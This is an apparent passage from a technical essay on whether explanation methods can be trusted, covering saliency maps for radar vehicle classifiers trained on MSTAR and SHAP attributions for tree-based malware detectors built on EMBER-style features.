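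The remaining standards cover matters such as relevance to the reader, clear argument, accuracy and the use of visual material. The chart counts as visual material but otherwise contributes little that an analyst could paste into a report. It is mainly useful for the analyst's own checking beforehand.

Meeting the directive would not make a judgement correct either. Marcoci and colleagues point out that the directive rests on the assumptions that people can apply its standards consistently, that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. Anyone who proposes explanations as a safeguard relies on much the same assumptions. The last matters most here, because an analyst can reason clearly from a chart that is unfaithful to the model and end up further from the truth.

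The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issued Directive 203, published an ethics framework for AI in 2020. The framework calls for explanation but sets no fixed standard, so teams have to decide how much explainability the system's purpose requires. They also have to consider how they assessed its accuracy, how they will mark its outputs as coming from AI, and how they would answer a reader of the intelligence who asks, "How do you know this?" For the ship, a good answer would name the receivers that lost its signal and the registry that recorded its new flag, and would give the share of ships previously picked out by the model that turned out to be smugglers. The attribution chart contains none of those facts, though it could help an analyst decide which to look up first.

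## Saliency maps for radar and overhead images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from radio echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite. It works at night and in any weather, so it is valuable for finding military vehicles. But the images are hard to read. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points on a speckled background called clutter, with a dark shadow behind it where the radar beam could not reach. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues note in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person cannot tell one type of vehicle from another. Classifiers score very highly on this task, and a saliency map laid over the image seems an obvious way to check whether they recognised the vehicle or something around it.

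### The background problem in MSTAR

MSTAR, a public set of radar images, has been the main test for these classifiers since DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released it in the late 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard set-up, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17° and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15°. Modern networks get about 99% of them right.

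The training and test images are more alike than their different angles suggest. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that both sets show the same vehicles, in the same configuration and at the same positions. The ground around each vehicle is therefore the same in both sets. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, add that all the images of one vehicle type often have the same background. If the tanks stood on one patch of field and the trucks on another, a classifier could score well by learning to recognize the ground instead of the vehicles.

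All the sites were flat grassland, which sounds too uniform to help. But the height, density and water content of vegetation affect how it scatters radar, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They describe the difference with the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle, $\bar m_{\text{target}}$, with that of the ground, $\bar m_{\text{clutter}}$:

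$$\text{SCR}=20\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\bar m_{\text{target}}}{\bar m_{\text{clutter}}}\right)$$

In MSTAR this ratio differs between types of vehicle, and the differences are much the same in the training and test images, so a network can use the ratio to help identify the vehicle. To test whether networks do this, Li and colleagues rescaled the brightness of the ground so that the ratio fell at random between 11 and 14 decibels for every type. The networks then relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still relied on it a good deal, probably because rescaling leaves its texture intact.

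Nobody outside the original project can fully trace the cause of the correlation, because the collection details that might explain it are not public (Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*).

### How much the vehicle contributes

Belloni and colleagues trained a network on complete MSTAR images, then blacked out parts of the test images and counted how many it still classified correctly. Random guessing would classify 10% of them correctly.

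| Visible in the test image | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

On average, hiding the ground reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but results varied widely between vehicles. From the ground alone, the network identified 70% of the images of the BTR70, an armoured personnel carrier. It identified only 4% of the images of the ZSU air defence vehicle from the ground alone, but 99% from the vehicle alone.

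The network identified the ZIL truck 97% of the time with only the ground visible. It may be using the ground as a shortcut, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may instead default to "ZIL" whenever its confidence is low. The scores also share a weakness with deletion tests, because the network was never trained on half-black images.

Shaya avoided this problem by training and testing on images with the same part removed. Blanking the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128 by 128 image leaves a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained only on these frames reached 73.3% on MSTAR, so it classified most images correctly without seeing the vehicle. Another network, trained on the vehicle and its immediate surroundings with the rest of the image blanked, reached 98.5%. The experiment measures how much information the ground contains, but a network trained on whole images might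 use all of that information or none of it.

To estimate how much networks actually use each part of the image, Li and colleagues applied the Shapley rule with three players, the target (the vehicle), its shadow and the clutter (the ground). They replaced each removed region with faint random noise instead of black, because shadows are already dark. Across eight networks, the ground received between 27% and 50% of the credit and the vehicle between 27% and 53%. The network with the highest share for the ground also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so high accuracy did not reveal reliance on the ground. In another network, the vehicle's credit was negative for the four vehicle types with the lowest signal-to-clutter ratios, which means that covering the vehicle with noise helped the network identify it.

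These percentages are rough. Li and colleagues gave the ground 34% of the credit in a network called MVGGNet, and Peng and colleagues gave it 33%. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reported 56%, with two regions per image instead of three and a different experimental setting.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that replace the background. Peng and colleagues took six normally trained networks and replaced the clutter around each test vehicle with real clutter from elsewhere in the MSTAR collection. Accuracy fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) made similar swaps in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, using patches that showed small buildings, trees, roads and car parks. By Shaya's account, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. An analyst who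 moved such a classifier from the test range to a real road could expect a similar drop.

ATRNet-STAR, a newer benchmark, has the same flaw. It contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, which its makers contrasted with MSTAR's single grass field. But its standard split takes training and test images from the same scenes, and Shaya's network reached 63.3% accuracy from the background alone, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in new ones. A network that had seen only the vehicles did better in the new scenes, at 30.8%, because it was not misled by backgrounds that pointed to the wrong vehicle.

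Pre-training on radar images did not teach a network to ignore the ground in Shaya's test. SARATR-X, which its developers had pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 79.2% on MSTAR from the background alone, compared with 73.3% for a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs. The two networks had the same score on whole images.

### Checking a map against the ground

These experiments give a tester something to check a saliency map against. Write $a_i$ for the map's value at pixel $i$ and $C$ for the set of pixels that show the ground. The share of the attribution that falls on the ground is

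$$r=\frac{\sum_{i\in C}|a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

The share of attribution that falls on the ground needs a baseline, because most of a radar image is ground. If the vehicle occupies a 64 by 64 square in a 128 by 128 image, the ground covers 75% of the pixels, and a map of random dots would put about 75% of its attribution there. A share of 40% in such an image may sound high, but it means that attribution is concentrated on the vehicle.

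The tester then trains a second network on the ground alone. Shaya's network reached 74.9% on MSTAR with a square of that size blanked out. If the map for an ordinary MSTAR classifier puts only 5% of its attribution on the ground, either the classifier ignores a very informative clue or the map fails to show that the classifier uses it.

Swapping the ground in an image can show whether a network relies on it. Peng and colleagues also trained versions of their six networks on vehicles with blank or noisy backgrounds, so that the ground would not help identify the vehicle. The ground's Shapley share dropped below 10% in all six, and swapping in real clutter now lowered their accuracy by less than five percentage points. A map concentrated on the vehicle would be accurate for these networks but badly wrong for the ordinary versions, although both versions have almost the same accuracy on the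 standard test.

Published studies using saliency maps disagree about whether MSTAR classifiers rely on the ground around the vehicle. Shaya describes a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) applied all three methods and concluded that clutter "plays no role". The two networks may have differed, but Li, Peng and their colleagues found that the ground received at least 24% of the credit in every normally trained network they measured. A claim that it received none therefore needs a swap test, since heatmaps alone are weak support.

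The choice of method also matters. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues applied nine attribution methods to six networks at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They used SAMPLE, a related collection with simulated images for training and real ones for testing, and estimated faithfulness with a version of the deletion test. Deconvolution seemed to give faithful maps for only two of the networks, while feature ablation, which replaces small patches one at a time, seemed to do so for all six. Plain gradient maps did poorly throughout. A method that works on one network may therefore fail on another, and Bauer and colleagues advise using several methods.

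Some errors in saliency maps come from how the maps are calculated. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement of the gradient map, multiplies each pixel's credit by the difference between that pixel and a baseline image, which is usually black. A radar shadow is already almost black, so it gets almost no credit even if the network depends on it heavily. Belloni and colleagues' network did depend on shadows, since hiding them cut its accuracy from 98% to 65%. Bauer and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about shadows from such maps. They also found that KernelSHAP, a way of estimating SHAP values, spread credit from the vehicle onto the ground because its square patches covered parts of both.

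### Scrambling the weights

A tester can also find out whether a map depends on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that needs no knowledge of what the right map would look like:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
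3. Randomise the next layer down as well, compute another map, and continue until the network has no trained weights left.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for instance by ranking the pixels in both and calculating the correlation between the rankings.

Once all its weights have been replaced, the network has lost everything it learned, so a saliency map that still looks the same cannot have reflected that learning. The map should change with the weights, as it does for the two-input model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose gradient map is the pair $(w_1,w_2)$.

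Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, when the experimenters scrambled the network's layers. Guided Backprop maps stayed nearly the same however many layers were scrambled. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on their way back through the network, and people like it for its crisp images. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, also stayed nearly the same.

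When the experimenters tested integrated gradients on a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative values were jumbled. The correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed values. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the image, so the image's shapes appear in the map whatever the weights are.

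Adebayo and colleagues also ran the same photographs through an edge detector, which is simple software that traces outlines without a neural network or any training. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, particularly Guided Backprop's.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of the handwritten digit in a test image, as if the network had recognised it. They thought an analyst might well accept the integrated gradients maps from this network as legitimate.

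Radar images seem likely to cause the same confusion. The vehicle is usually the brightest object and has the sharpest edges, so a map that behaves like an edge detector would highlight it even if the network classified the image by the grass. Peng and colleagues used Guided Backprop maps to illustrate their work. The maps highlighted mainly the vehicle for their retrained networks, but also the ground for the ordinary ones. Their conclusion is sound because the swap test supports it. But the difference between the maps is odd if Guided Backprop does not depend on the model.

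*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a likely reason. It showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. In a photograph of a single object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both outline the object, since there is little else to outline. The paper therefore used images containing two things, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop marked the correct one in each case, and its maps differed from those of a random network. Both it and the plain gradient passed this version of the test, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. A radar image also contains two things a network could use, the vehicle and the ground, so this version is more relevant to MSTAR.

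A saliency map can also pass the test too easily. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result depends on how the tester draws the random weights. It suggested that scrambling the weights makes the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map might then pass because the added noise changed it, even if it never described the trained network well.

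The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The test can't show that, because a program that used the network's weights to scatter dots at random would also pass. A map that fails on the analyst's own kind of image is not worth showing, and one that passes still needs something like the swap test.

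### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Testers swap the ground in an image when they already suspect that the model relies on it. Saliency maps would be far more valuable if they revealed shortcuts nobody had suspected.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts by planting artificial ones in images and training networks that verifiably relied on them. They tried feature attributions, a method that measures the influence of a named concept, and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on an output. All were ineffective when the user did not know what the shortcut was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the network did not use, which could lead an analyst to discard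 a sound classifier.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on the same problem, again with the shortcut unknown in advance, and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective. Such research can compare a network that uses the shortcut with one that does not, but an analyst normally has only one network. Even a real difference between the two networks' maps could therefore be hard for an analyst to use.

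The history of MSTAR fits the pessimistic view better, because researchers discovered its background problem without saliency maps. By Shaya's account, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting the shared clutter. Simonyan and colleagues published their gradient maps eight years later, so Heiligers and Huizing's heatmaps confirmed a known problem when they highlighted the ground in 2018. Researchers also discovered the problem in ATRNet-STAR without saliency maps. The dataset's creators suspected the background because accuracy collapsed in new scenes, and Shaya confirmed it by masking.

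Some shortcuts have no specific location in an image, so a saliency map cannot mark them. Shaya trained a network on 30 types of vehicle seen from both 15° and 60°, and on another ten seen only from 15°. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the 60° images of those ten types, averaged over four choices of which types to leave out. When none of the types had training images at 60°, accuracy was 22.4%. Adding 60° images of the 30 types lowered accuracy on the other ten because the network assigned 89.5% of their 60° images to one of the 30. It had apparently learned that any image that looked like a 60° view must show one of those 30 types.

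That look comes partly from how the vehicle itself reflects radar at a steep angle. A saliency map could highlight the vehicle, as an analyst would want, even though the identification is wrong. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of the image with that of the nearest reference image for each candidate vehicle, and referring the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This check doesn't need a saliency map, and the system already has the angles on record.

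### Whether highlights help people

None of these radar studies tested whether analysts identify vehicles better with a saliency map than without one. There is little controlled evidence on that question, either for military targets or for X-ray screening of baggage. The DARPA-funded trials used a simple tank game. Even if baggage screeners benefit from software that draws a box around a possible weapon, a saliency map could still mislead them, because it is supposed to show why the classifier chose its label, not just where to look.

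In new scenes, Shaya's network misidentified 77% of the vehicles. A saliency map that crisply outlines each vehicle could make the wrong labels look well founded. Nobody has measured how many analysts would accept them, so there is good reason to run that experiment before relying on such maps.

The edge detector would make a good placebo in a test of whether saliency maps help analysts. One group would see the saliency map, another would see no explanation, and a third would see an edge detector's outline in the same colours as the map. If the outline helped as much as the map, the benefit would not come from showing the classifier's reasoning. The images would have to include many vehicles on unfamiliar ground, where the classifier's label is often wrong.

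## Feature attributions for malware classifiers

Many malware classifiers take a table of measurements as input, such as a program's size and the Windows functions it calls. When a classifier flags a program, the attribution is a list of named features, which an analyst can check more easily than a highlighted area of a radar image. The security company Elastic chose SHAP for a public benchmark detector, arguing that only Shapley values could give a "full model explanation". But the measurements overlap heavily, and SHAP can divide credit among overlapping features in more than one way.

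### How a program becomes a row of numbers

A static classifier judges a program without running it. Windows programs use the Portable Executable format, which begins with headers that describe the file and continues with sections that hold code and data. An import table lists the functions that the program borrows from Windows and other libraries. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, turned 1.1 million of these files into eight groups of features and released them so that researchers could train detectors. The table shows seven of the groups, with values from one file. (The eighth lists functions that a file offers to other programs, and this file offers none.)

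| Group | What it records | Example file |
|---|---|---|
| General | File size and simple counts | 33,334 bytes, 41 imports |
| Headers | Compile time, type of machine, code size | 3,584 bytes of code |
| Sections | Name, size and entropy of each section | ".text": 3,584 bytes, entropy 6.37 |
| Imports | Borrowed functions and their libraries | GetTickCount from KERNEL32.dll, and others |
| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 byte values occurs | Byte value 0: 3,818 times |
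| Byte-entropy histogram | Which byte values occur in orderly and disorderly stretches | 256 counts |
| Strings | Statistics on readable text | 170 strings, average length 8.17, 1,389 characters in all |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the bytes are, from 0 to 8 bits per byte. Compressed or encrypted data comes close to 8.

A detector needs the same number of columns for every file (2,351 in Anderson and Roth's software), but programs import different functions. The software therefore puts each function's name through a hash, a calculation that assigns it to one of 1,024 slots. Several functions can share a slot, so an attribution to "import slot 417" doesn't identify a function until someone checks which of the file's imports fall there.

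Anderson and Roth's baseline detector consists of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the file has more than 20 imports, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. The detector adds the 100 numbers to get its score. It caught more than 98% of the malware while flagging fewer than 1% of the harmless files. Anderson and Roth called the collection of files relatively easy, though, because more than 40 antivirus products had already recognised every malicious file in it.

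Many of the features depend on one another. Some can be calculated from others. For example, 170 strings with an average length of 8.17 characters contain 1,389 characters in total. Others repeat the same fact, such as the 3,584 bytes of code recorded in both the header and the section list. Many also have a common cause. Malware authors often "pack" a program, which means compressing or encrypting its code and adding a small routine that unpacks it in memory. Packing alters most of the row, because it raises the entropy, evens out the byte histogram, hides most of the readable strings, shortens the import list and often changes the section names.

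Newer feature sets have more of this overlap. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) expanded the row to 2,568 numbers. One addition is the gap between the date of a file's digital signature and its compile time, and the compile time was already in the table.

### An early ranking of explanation methods

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files, and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code. The comparison used six criteria:

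- Descriptive accuracy, measured with a deletion test.
- Sparsity, meaning that a few features receive most of the credit. An analyst can't examine thousands.
- Completeness, which requires a usable explanation for every possible input.
- Stability, or whether repeated runs on the same file pick out the same top features.
- Efficiency, meaning speed.
- Robustness, or whether the explanation still matches the prediction when someone tries to separate the two.

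Warnecke and colleagues judged none of the six methods robust. In general, someone who builds a model can make its attributions misleading. The table gives averages over the four networks for the criteria they could measure numerically.

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 100% | 0.3 |
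| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 100% | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 35% | 0.2 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 100% | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 29% | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 28% | 4.8 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the classifier's score backwards through the network, keeping the total the same at every layer. LEMNA is similar to LIME but designed for security data. Warnecke and colleagues recommended integrated gradients and LRP, which use the network's internal weights, over methods that only submit altered inputs to the model.

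SHAP did badly partly because of how it samples. It set random features of each file to zero and observed whether the classifier's verdict changed. In the Android data, a few features make an app look malicious and many make it look harmless, so zeroing features of a harmless app rarely changed the verdict to malicious. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero.

These results have limited bearing on the EMBER detectors, which use decision trees. Warnecke and colleagues used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random samples. Decision trees can use an exact algorithm, TreeSHAP, which gives the same credits on every run with the same settings. The two methods that performed best also need gradients or network layers, which trees do not have. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a later evaluation of neural networks for security, again found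 that methods using the network's internals were better at identifying relevant features. It also found large disagreements between methods, and the security experts consulted for the study found the explanations hard to use.

In all four systems, Warnecke and colleagues found shortcuts, features unrelated to security that contributed strongly to the predictions. The PDF detector, for instance, gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document. These findings are more encouraging than those from experiments with planted shortcuts in images, where explanations failed to reveal a shortcut that the user didn't already suspect. Named features probably help, because an expert can see that paper size is an odd reason to call a file malicious.

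### Mixtures of files that could not exist

Mohseni and colleagues argue that SHAP has a deeper problem with malware that better sampling would not solve. SHAP treats features as players who can join or leave a game independently, but a program's features depend on one another.

Interventional SHAP fills in missing values from other files, so it might keep the example file's 170 strings and their average length of 8.17 but take the total number of characters, 20,000, from a larger program. No file can have that combination, since 170 strings of that length contain 1,389 characters. The detector still scores the mixture, because every row of numbers leads to some leaf in every tree. That score is used to calculate the credits, although nothing in training made the detector's scores reliable for such rows.

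Mohseni and colleagues prove that this happens whenever groups of features are dependent. Write $X_C$ for the features that SHAP keeps and $X_{\bar C}$ for those it replaces. Real files follow the joint distribution $P(X_C,X_{\bar C})$, while the mixtures follow $P(X_C)\,P(X_{\bar C})$, as if the two parts had nothing to do with each other. The mutual information measures how far apart these distributions are:

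$$I(X_C;X_{\bar C})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(X_C,X_{\bar C})\,\|\,P(X_C)\,P(X_{\bar C})\bigr)$$

It is zero only if the two parts are independent. Otherwise the mixtures, taken together, differ from real files. The proof doesn't show how many of them are impossible, or how much they change the credits.

To show that the condition holds in practice, Mohseni and colleagues measured feature correlations in EMBER-2018, an updated version of Anderson and Roth's data, and in BODMAS, which contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless files from 2019 and 2020. In both datasets, the byte histogram, entropy and string features formed a correlated cluster, as one would expect from packing.

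For EMBER-2024, the collection that Joyce and colleagues built, Mohseni and colleagues measured interaction information, which is positive when two groups of features together reveal more about the verdict than the sum of what each reveals alone. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the headers, imports, signatures and data directories (a list of where things are in the file). These values don't show that the mixtures are unrealistic, although Mohseni and colleagues take them as further evidence of it. Suppose a file is malicious exactly when two independent, fair coin tosses land differently. Each toss alone reveals nothing about the verdict and the two together determine it, so the interaction information is a full bit, yet every combination of tosses is realistic. Header and signature features do depend on each other, as the date gap shows, but the evidence for that comes from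 how the features are defined.

### Why redundant features share the credit

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations of feature values by choosing missing values that are consistent with the known ones. The drawback is that a known feature also gets credit for the information it provides about the missing ones.

Take a detector that reads one feature, the entropy. Its average score over all files is 0.2, and it gives a certain packed file 0.8, so SHAP has a rise of 0.6 to divide. Suppose the table has $m=4$ features that each reveal exactly how the file is packed, so that anyone who knows one can work out the other three. The credits follow in five steps:

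1. When no feature is known, the expected score is the average, 0.2.
2. When any one of the four is known, the entropy follows from it, so the expected score is already 0.8. This holds even if the known feature is one that the detector never reads.
3. Further features add nothing, because the expected score stays at 0.8.
4. In any order of revealing the features, the one that comes first therefore gets the whole 0.6 and the other three get zero.
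5. There are 24 possible orders, and each feature comes first in six of them. Its average credit is $0.6\times 6/24=0.15$.

The same argument works for any number of features. Feature $j$ comes first in $(m-1)!$ of the $m!$ orders, a share of $1/m$. If $g(r_1)$ is the detector's score for this file, based on the one feature $R_1$ that it reads, then

$$\phi_j=\frac{(m-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(g(r_1)-\mathbb{E}[g(R_1)]\bigr)=\frac{g(r_1)-\mathbb{E}[g(R_1)]}{m},\qquad j=1,\dots,m$$

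The analyst sees four equal bars of 0.15, one for the entropy and three for features that the detector ignores. If a developer adds six more features of the same kind, every bar shrinks to 0.06, although the detector and the file haven't changed. Interventional SHAP would assign 0.6 to the entropy and 0 to the other features.

The overlap doesn't have to be perfect. Mohseni and colleagues also work out the case of two features, where the detector reads only $B$, and $R$ is merely correlated with it:

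$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

If files with as few readable strings as this one have an average score of 0.5, and the average for all files is 0.2, the string count gets an attribution of $\tfrac12(0.5-0.2)=0.15$. The entropy gets the remaining 0.45.

The sign of a feature's credit can also reverse when an analyst computes the credits from a different collection of files. Suppose that most programs with few strings in a second collection are small, harmless utilities. Programs with few strings have an average score of 0.1 there, compared with 0.3 for the whole collection. The string count's credit is now $\tfrac12(0.1-0.3)=-0.1$, so a feature that seemed to make the file look malicious now seems to make it look harmless, even though the detector never reads the string count. This example proves that reversals can happen. Mohseni and colleagues'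 experiments measure the correlations that make reversals possible, not how often they occur in real malware data.

### The experiment with copied features

Mohseni and colleagues trained detectors with LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular programs for building sets of decision trees. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one.

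| Collection | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER-2018 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| EMBER-2024 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| BODMAS | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The reason for using accurate detectors was to rule out poor models as the cause of odd explanations. (Accuracy on these collections doesn't carry over to all malware. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first, and their own detectors struggled with them.)

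Next came a test of the $1/m$ result on EMBER-2018. Mohseni and colleagues added an exact copy of each of 20 features to the table and computed the credits again. With two identical features, $m=2$, so each original should lose half its credit. The originals' total fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of

$$1-\frac{2.061}{4.08}\approx 0.495$$

against a predicted 0.50. The copies received 2.262. When Mohseni and colleagues varied the number of added copies from 0 to 100, the originals lost 44.6% of their credit on average with LightGBM. With XGBoost the mean loss was 37.9% and the median only 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80%, while others occasionally gained credit.

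Mohseni and colleagues write that they held the detector fixed, so that only SHAP's division of the credit changed, but this is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) explain in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that both standard versions of TreeSHAP give zero credit to a feature that no tree tests. Trees trained before the copies existed cannot test them. If the detector had stayed the same, TreeSHAP would have given the copies no credit, and the originals would have kept all 4.08.

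Mohseni and colleagues' explanation of the results also suggests retraining. They say LightGBM's results level off because additional copies "enter few or no splits", and XGBoost's are erratic because of how it breaks ties between identical features. Both programs choose splits, the tests at each branch of a tree, only during training. They therefore most likely trained new trees on the enlarged table and used "fixed" to mean the type of detector and its settings. This is an inference, because they don't specify which version of SHAP they used. A conditional estimate that doesn't rely on the trees' structure could credit unused copies in a fixed detector, but tie-breaking would then not affect the result.

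The difference matters because a detector that splits on a copy uses it, so changing the copy's value alone would change the score. Crediting the copy then describes the new detector faithfully, whereas the $1/m$ result concerns credit for features that the detector ignores. The close match between 0.495 and 0.50 doesn't show which case applies. A training program that chose at random between two identical columns would use each about half the time, and a perfectly faithful explanation would also show the originals losing half their credit.

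Retraining better explains some of the other results. For a feature with 100 exact copies, the $1/m$ rule predicts a loss of 99%, but LightGBM's losses settled between 40% and 50%. The rule also predicts an even split between identical features, but XGBoost didn't produce one. A cleaner experiment would save the trained trees, add the copies only to the data used for the explanation, and compute conditional SHAP directly.

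The proofs don't depend on this experiment, so the criticism of conditional SHAP stands. The experiment probably shows a separate problem. If a company retrains its detector with a few extra columns, the attribution for entropy could halve with no change in accuracy. An analyst would be wrong to conclude from this that entropy now matters less, because the detector could be getting the same information from a different column.

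### What the standard software computes

An analyst who runs SHAP on a tree-based detector usually doesn't get conditional SHAP, and usually isn't warned about the choice. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default setting computes interventional values if the user supplies a background set of files (it suggests 100 to 1,000). If the user supplies none, the library switches to a method called "tree path dependent".

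When a feature is missing, path-dependent TreeSHAP follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights each by the share of training files that took it. Its developers meant it to approximate conditional SHAP, but Filom and colleagues show that it differs from both conditional and interventional SHAP, even with very large datasets. The credit it assigns to each feature depends on the tree's internal structure as well as the tree's output scores.

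A small example shows the effect. A detector gives a file 1 if it has both high entropy and few imports, and 0 otherwise. Of 100 training files, 40 have both properties, 40 have neither, 10 have only high entropy and 10 have only few imports. One version of the tree tests entropy first and another tests imports first, but they give every file the same score. For a file with both properties, the method produces these values:

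| | Entropy tested first | Imports tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither feature known | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score with only entropy known | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score with only imports known | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score with both known | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Credit to entropy** | **0.45** | **0.15** |
| **Credit to imports** | **0.15** | **0.45** |

When only entropy is known, the first tree follows its high-entropy branch, where 40 of the 50 training files had few imports, and gives 0.8. The second tree splits first on import count, which is missing, and gives 0.5 because half the training files went each way at that split. Interventional and conditional SHAP would both give each feature 0.3, whichever tree the detector used.

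The arrangement can even change the sign of a feature's credit. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make identical predictions but give the same feature path-dependent credits with opposite signs. Malware analysts who use the library without background files are therefore exposed to this problem, which is unrelated to the $1/m$ rule. They can avoid it by supplying background files.

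### Explaining the detector or the data

A good defence of conditional SHAP is that it answers a different question from interventional SHAP. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional values describe a particular model, while conditional values describe the patterns in the data. On this view, crediting a feature the model doesn't use is a mistake only if the reader wanted to know what the model used.

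Interventional and conditional SHAP each did better on the task that suited them. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, then set each applicant's top-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. Conditional SHAP had given some credit to features that the model didn't use, and changing those features didn't affect the prediction.

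A second experiment simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 genes out of 1,000. Here the aim was to find those 40 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of them. The model had tended to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest, so a faithful account of the model would have missed genes that affected the response.

Malware research includes both kinds of task. Someone studying what packed files have in common may want all four features from the earlier example listed. Conditional credit can also reveal indirect reliance on a feature, as Chen and colleagues point out for sensitive personal data. For example, a developer might remove the compile time from the table because it is a shortcut, but the detector might still recover it from the version of the software that built the file. Adding the compile time back only for the explanation could reveal this, although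 a simple correlation check might too.

An analyst judging a flag has the narrower question of whether this detector flagged this file for a sound reason. Interventional SHAP comes closer to answering it. Janzing and colleagues' argument for the interventional score also applies here, because a detector's response to an impossible mixture of feature values is still a fact about the detector. That fact is not always relevant, though, because no real file will ever produce that response. An analyst could reduce the problem by replacing each group of dependent features together, so that the string count, average length and total length always come from the same file.

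Grouping also helps with conditional SHAP. Four redundant features with bars of 0.15 each look like four weak reasons, but they add up to 0.6, and that total would stay the same however many redundant features shared it. A single bar labelled "signs of packing" would show their combined weight more clearly, though it would no longer show which of the four the detector used. Filom and colleagues mention grouping dependent features as a way to bring the two kinds of SHAP closer together.

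Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Mohseni and colleagues similarly accept SHAP as a limited diagnostic, provided the user states the data distribution and checks the result against knowledge of malware. For a flag in a SOC, this would mean storing the SHAP version, the background files and the detector version with the chart.

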